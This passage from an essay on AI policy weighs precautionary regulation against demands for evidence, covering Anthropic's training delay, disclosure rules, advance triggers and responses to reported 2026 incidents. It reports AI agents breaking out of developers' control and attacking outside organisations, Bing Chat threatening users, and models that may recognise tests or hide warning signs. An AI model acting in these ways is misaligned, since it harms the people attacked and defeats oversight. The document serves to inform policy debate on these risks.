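In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of a model's training. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one lay behind the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

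Anthropic's delay is the clearest precautionary act by a developer in 2026, because the company did not wait for something to go wrong. On the earlier assumptions, a six-week delay loses about 0.12 units, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.012 percentage points. It is unknown whether the extra work on security and alignment lowers the risk by that much.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its precautions are good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The pause was also incomplete, since Amodei acknowledged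 that smaller-scale research had continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay more than satisfies Rio's version of the principle, but not Wingspread's, because Anthropic judges its own evidence and the public has no part in the decision.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement.

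Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the rest of Amodei's proposed law. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers including loss of control, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. They could also hold back models that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei compared the proposal with the compulsory rules for aviation and medicines.

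Such a law would satisfy the Commission's version of the principle. It would also satisfy part of Wingspread's if companies had to prove control before training. Its strictness would depend on the thresholds, and Amodei proposed no values for them. He wrote that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without arguing for it.

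Amodei still considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely (reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). That lets the company continue by default, whereas Wingspread's rule would have it wait until it had convinced other people that its systems are safe.

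A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass human intelligence. A public authority could use such limits as proportionate measures under the Commission's version of the precautionary principle, but it would first need a way to measure the gap and a reason for choosing a particular limit.

Representative Casar responded to Amodei by calling again for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The bill he proposed with Senator Sanders would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. That goes beyond even the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, which would let a developer go ahead after proving that humans could control its AI.

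## The demand for empirical evidence before restrictions

The permanent ban that Casar and Sanders propose would stop people from building a technology because of a catastrophe that nobody has observed. Many scientists, investors and politicians want better evidence before governments go that far, though few of them reject regulation altogether. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe this camp in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* as wanting to avoid "highly committal policy" without compelling evidence.

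### The position in its holders' words

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from the state opposed it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also asked three academics to draft principles for a better law.

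Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep current rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Yann LeCun argues that the systems people fear do not exist yet. He has compared regulating superintelligence now to regulating jet travel before anyone had built a jet engine.

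Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They examine three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to human extinction by AI. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it. The third is personal judgement, but in a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of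 the trained forecasters put it close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

Forecasters' track records cannot settle who is right about very unlikely dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. Someone who rates a one-in-a-million danger at 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

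They conclude from this that the state, in a liberal democracy, should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore argue that people who want restrictions have to justify their estimates, and that opponents do not carry the same burden. Max More also defended this burden of proof, but he based it on the value of innovation rather than on political legitimacy.

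*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. It recommends resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. For example, a hospital that keeps offline backups and can work on paper for a week is better protected against a cyberattack by either a criminal or an escaped agent, and the benefit is clear without estimating the odds of either. The paper also calls on governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. It argues that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

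Their criticism of the numbers is convincing and fits the survey results, in which a change of wording could double the median, but it does not show that the risk is low. One reader of the 2024 essay asked how its authors could be confident that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Resilience also helps only when people are still able to recover. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks, but points out that analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty and can ask experts for more than probabilities.

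### Evidence of what

People who ask for evidence may want to know whether a harm has happened, how it would happen, or whether a proposed remedy would prevent it. The answers for AI agents depend on the harm.

| Evidence wanted | Break-ins by agents | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: has it happened? | Yes, in 2026 | No |
| Mechanism: how would it come about? | Investigators have traced most of the steps | Researchers have described possible steps and dispute whether they would work |
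| Remedy: would the proposed measure prevent it at an acceptable cost? | Good evidence for isolation and prompt responses to alerts | No direct evidence for a ban, a delay or resilience |

Lofgren's letter asked for evidence of harm. That is reasonable for a danger that society can survive and study, but evidence of how a harm would happen can be enough by itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested, observes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. Physicists can predict this because they understand the weapon. Nobody understands a future AI agent nearly as well, so LeCun's objection applies mainly to this second kind of evidence, because people cannot trace how a machine would fail before they know how it works.

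Evidence about remedies gets the least attention, although everyone who proposes one should provide it. Advocates of a ban should be able to explain why rivals would not build the system in secret, and those who rely on resilience should be able to explain how society would recover from an agent that resists. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate scientists can compare a policy with a world in which nobody cuts emissions, but AI has no such baseline because companies already work on making their products controllable in order to sell them.

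### Why the evidence may come too late

An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote at length, described an evidence dilemma for policymakers. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared when the danger arrives, and it may be too late to reduce it, especially if AI's abilities improve in sudden leaps.

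David Collingridge described a version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), long before modern AI. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The internet followed this course. Its designers wrote the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count connected machines, and it spread to 5–10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues report that researchers had known of security weaknesses like these for years, and that many survived because so much had been built on top of them.

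Collingridge's answer was to proceed by trial and error, in small steps, with flexible designs and decisions spread among many people, so that society learns quickly and each mistake does little damage. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this. It is good advice for any mistake that people can survive and correct. The evidence dilemma is worse than Collingridge's in one respect, because he described late changes as expensive, while a change after a permanent loss of control may be impossible.

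A permanent loss of control over AI would leave almost no earlier record to learn from. If the chance of one were 1% a year, there would be about a 90% probability of getting through ten years without it. If the chance were 0.01% a year, that probability would be 99.9%. Ten years without a loss of control would therefore hardly help to distinguish a serious danger from a negligible one, and the first event that would help is the catastrophe itself. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people worry about.

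Lesser failures can provide some of the missing evidence. Aviation authorities collect confidential reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from. This works if small failures come before large ones and have similar causes. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, expects some such warnings from AI, but thinks a real superintelligence would understand their effect on people and try not to give any.

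### The reply from "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy"

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but they object when officials cite a lack of evidence to postpone the rules that would produce it. To show how old this argument is, they print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess the sources. One comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the third is from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

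The evidence that exists, they argue, is also a biased sample of what there is to know:

- **Disclosure.** In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
- **Measurement.** Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements. Subtler bias and effects on society are harder to measure, so they get less study.
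- **Precedent.** The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record made engineers less attentive to warnings.
- **Money.** A large majority of academic computer scientists have at some time taken funding from big technology companies or worked for them.

The Challenger example also shows that a short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. By the method behind the rule of three, nine missions without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per mission.

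Casper and colleagues found the last bias within the evidence-first camp. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal rules. Five of the 17 had not listed their ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. The authors later added a note that some affiliations were missing, but did not name them. These unlisted ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute its argument, which people without such ties also make.

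The most useful part of the reply by Casper and colleagues is their distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a rule requiring nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they consider it a reason not to postpone process regulation, because governments come to understand the risks through documentation and reporting.

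Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals of the second kind. Governments would set up AI institutes and require developers to register their most advanced systems, even those they never release. Developers would document intended uses, internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing resources and any procedures for shutting a system down. The public would see a redacted version of these documents, and courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents. The table shows how many goals each jurisdiction met in February 2025, according to their assessment.

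| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 (one only in a proposal) | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 (all only in a proposal) | 3 (all only in a proposal) | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 (both only in a proposal) | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

No jurisdiction let courts compare documents, and none fully required independent risk assessments. But the scores count rules, which are an imperfect guide to how much anyone learns. The United Kingdom met only one goal, having an AI institute, yet that institute has since published some of the most informative results on how agents behave.

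Developers might complain about the burden, but Casper and colleagues answer that the largest ones have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They add that without a legal duty, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, since lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a defect can lose a lawsuit. They also address the worry that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later, arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

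### How well the precedents fit

Tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation by hiding evidence they already had. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt even as their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company called such projections speculative. There is no sign that AI companies are hiding similar proof that they will lose control of their systems, and Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives. But AI companies do know things that outsiders don't, as OpenAI did in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The precedents therefore support compulsory disclosure much more strongly than they support a ban.

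Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which the people raising the alarm were right, but other warnings have not been borne out. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. From 1977 American products containing the sweetener saccharin carried a cancer warning because it had caused tumours in rats. Congress removed the requirement in 2000, after researchers found that the way saccharin caused those tumours did not apply to people. In a smaller example from AI, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of it.

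Critics of false alarms can also sound exactly like the tobacco industry's doctor, because "we need more evidence" is the right response to a false alarm. The resemblance between the three quotations is therefore no evidence of whether AI is dangerous. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who have long disputed environmental predictions of doom recommend examining how a catastrophe would happen and what assumptions lie behind any probability assigned to it. They expect most new risks to resemble old ones and to need less sweeping remedies than either side supposes.

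The mistakes in these cases were not equally harmful or reversible. A needless warning on a packet of sweetener did little harm and was easy to withdraw, but a needless vaccination could not be undone. A needless incident report is more like the warning. A ban on advanced AI that turned out to be unnecessary would do far more harm, even if a later government lifted it.

### Rules that produce evidence

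The California Report takes this middle course. Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article, was one of the report's two lead writers. The report goes well beyond the broad milestones that Casper and colleagues had criticised as vague, though it endorses no particular bill. It recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, as Casado wanted, but it counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm.

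Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach. Because developers know most about their systems, they should disclose how they obtain data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. Outsiders would check the developers' claims, but many companies' terms of service forbid safety research without permission. Bommasani and colleagues support legal protection for people who do this research in good faith, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had already requested. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, including those who report dangerous but legal conduct, and creating a government system for reporting harms, modelled on those for aircraft and vaccines.

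In July 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, argued similarly in *Science* that policy should both follow the evidence and speed up its production. That September Governor Newsom, who had earlier asked for empirical evidence, accepted rules for collecting it when he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

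Both camps can have good reason to support such rules. Suppose, as before, that losing control would cost 1,000 units, and that a restriction would cost 10 units and remove the danger. Suppose also that the chance of losing control is either 0.1% or 5%, and nobody knows which. A worried official who thinks the two equally likely should restrict, at a cost of 10. A sceptic who is 90% sure of the lower figure expects to lose 5.9 units without the restriction, so she should not restrict. If a disclosure rule revealed the true figure in time, each would restrict only if it was 5%. The official's expected cost would fall from 10 to 5.5, and the sceptic's from 5.9 to 1.9. Both should therefore accept a disclosure rule that costs less than 4 units, although they disagree about the restriction.

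Reports from developers can show how often agents cross boundaries and how quickly staff respond, but they cannot show the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Unless someone has to act on the evidence, each new report can also become a reason to delay restrictions until the next one.

### Triggers agreed in advance

One way to avoid waiting endlessly for evidence is to agree in advance which observations will trigger which restrictions. Each side then has to commit before it knows which side the evidence will favour.

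OpenAI had written a trigger of this kind into its safety policy. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that the company had promised to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model would count as critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. After the July breach, Platformer thought the models seemed to have met this description and asked OpenAI whether they had, but the company did not answer. The description is harder to meet than Platformer suggests, since exploiting a new flaw in one company's package store does not show that a model could do the same to many well-defended critical systems. But the trigger is still flawed, because only OpenAI could decide whether its condition had been met.

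An American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give that decision to outsiders. According to MINT Lab (2026), Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. Licensed verifiers would continuously assess the largest developers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Department, which could then restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. Provisional orders would lapse after 45 days and final ones after 90, unless a new finding justified renewal. These time limits address the common fear that temporary restrictions become permanent. However, the condition for referral is very demanding, because the experts who disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability of a catastrophe would probably not agree that one is imminent.

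Triggers based on narrower events would be easier to apply because nobody would need to estimate the risk of extinction. For example, a regulator could suspend a training run whenever an agent reached an outside system without permission, and require the developer to show how it had closed the route. But such a trigger would apply only after something had gone wrong. A trigger based on test results could apply earlier, but it may never be set off if the model recognises the test, a problem Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025. They advise policymakers to allow for changes to both the thresholds and what those thresholds measure.

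Narayanan and Kapoor would probably resist triggers that depend on general intelligence. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from May 2025 arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Triggers based on what agents have done avoid that objection.

### How the sceptics responded to the summer of 2026

By August 2026 two companies had disclosed that their agents had attacked real organisations, so nobody could still ask for a first example. Narayanan and Kapoor changed their position the most visibly. Their September essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, includes a section on how new evidence had changed their views on AI safety. They agreed with security specialists that OpenAI had neglected its defences and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they wrote that controlling agents "is not a solved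 problem", and that controlling more capable ones will require adequate investment in better methods, usable tools and changes inside companies. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they regard standards for how companies govern themselves as a way to "pace the frontier".

In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now treat loss of control as a research problem that needs funding and rules, which is much closer to the view of the people they used to criticise. They have not fully adopted that view, and are still cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability.

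Others were unconvinced. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, thinks artificial general intelligence may already exist. Yet he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that existential risk from it is "a made-up risk" from science fiction, about as worrying as an alien landing. LeCun again blamed engineering failures. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argued that talk of an AI "civilization" and "conspiracy" distracts from OpenAI's human failures and inadequate safeguards. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected that the news treats people from the industry as the experts, whether they praise AI or fear it, and either ignores critics or labels them sceptics.

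Some of these positions are compatible with strict rules. Olson's complaint about safeguards would justify requiring better ones. Software can also break into a company without a will of its own, and Breakthrough Journal's two sceptics, who saw little sign that the agents had acted of their own volition, still found reason for concern.

A weaker response was that the attack had been a publicity stunt. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, met this claim repeatedly on social media and dismissed it, pointing out that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and drawn in law enforcement. A more careful article in Lawfare argued that OpenAI had turned a crisis into a product demonstration, without accusing the company of staging the breach. It borrowed the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's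 grandest claims and so also serves as advertising. This concern is a reason to rely on outside investigators, but it doesn't refute their findings.

The economist Tyler Cowen was somewhat reassured by how little damage the attack did, but Alexander replied that a mild cough can be the first symptom of cancer and light rain can be the edge of a hurricane. These comparisons work because doctors and meteorologists know from many earlier cases how cancers and hurricanes develop. There are no earlier cases of AI agents growing steadily more dangerous until people lose control of them, so although the breach shows that agents attack outsiders, it doesn't show how much worse the attacks will get.

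Buck Shlegeris, a researcher concerned about AI that pursues the wrong goals, warned others who share that concern against claiming too much. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case the attack could not show that such training fails. He worried that people who claimed it did show this would look foolish when more evidence came out.

### What would change their minds

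Lofgren's letter and Casado's article imply what evidence would justify restrictions, but don't state it exactly. Lofgren would presumably want documented mass harm, or clear evidence that models enable it, and Casado would want a measurement of how much danger AI adds beyond that of ordinary software. Neither specified a threshold. Kaplan's comparison with aliens doesn't suggest a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor have been more specific. In 2024 they wrote that risk estimates could in theory become reliable enough to guide policy, though they did not expect this to happen. They also said they would support making the safe arrival of human-level AI a global priority if they expected it before 2040. The forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human-level AI by then at 96%. They agreed with the figure, but only because the site defined human-level AI by exam results, which they considered too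 weak a definition to mean much for policy. Their 2025 essay contains predictions meant to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. In a later interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects the main effects to take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between a capable model and a changed economy. If AI transformed most industries within two or three years, they would have to admit they had been wrong.

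That is a fair test of their economic claim but a poor test of whether people can control agents. A developer could lose control of an unreleased model, like the main one in the July breach, before it had changed any industry. It would be more relevant to test whether known methods keep stopping agents as the agents improve. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that these methods can, with enough investment. If well-isolated agents kept escaping from companies that had followed the best available practice, that prediction would be wrong, and so would the explanation that the summer's incidents were ordinary negligence.

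On the other side, Bengio asks for very strong evidence from anyone who sees no danger, but doesn't say what would qualify. Two other proposals are more concrete. MIRI's draft treaty calls for a years-long record of solved alignment problems, and October's open letter calls for agreed containment standards. Casper and colleagues need no evidence of catastrophe to justify their 15 goals. For them, the case for stricter limits depends on what the resulting documents contain. None of them specifies how many years without a serious escape, under independent monitoring, would be enough to relax the rules.
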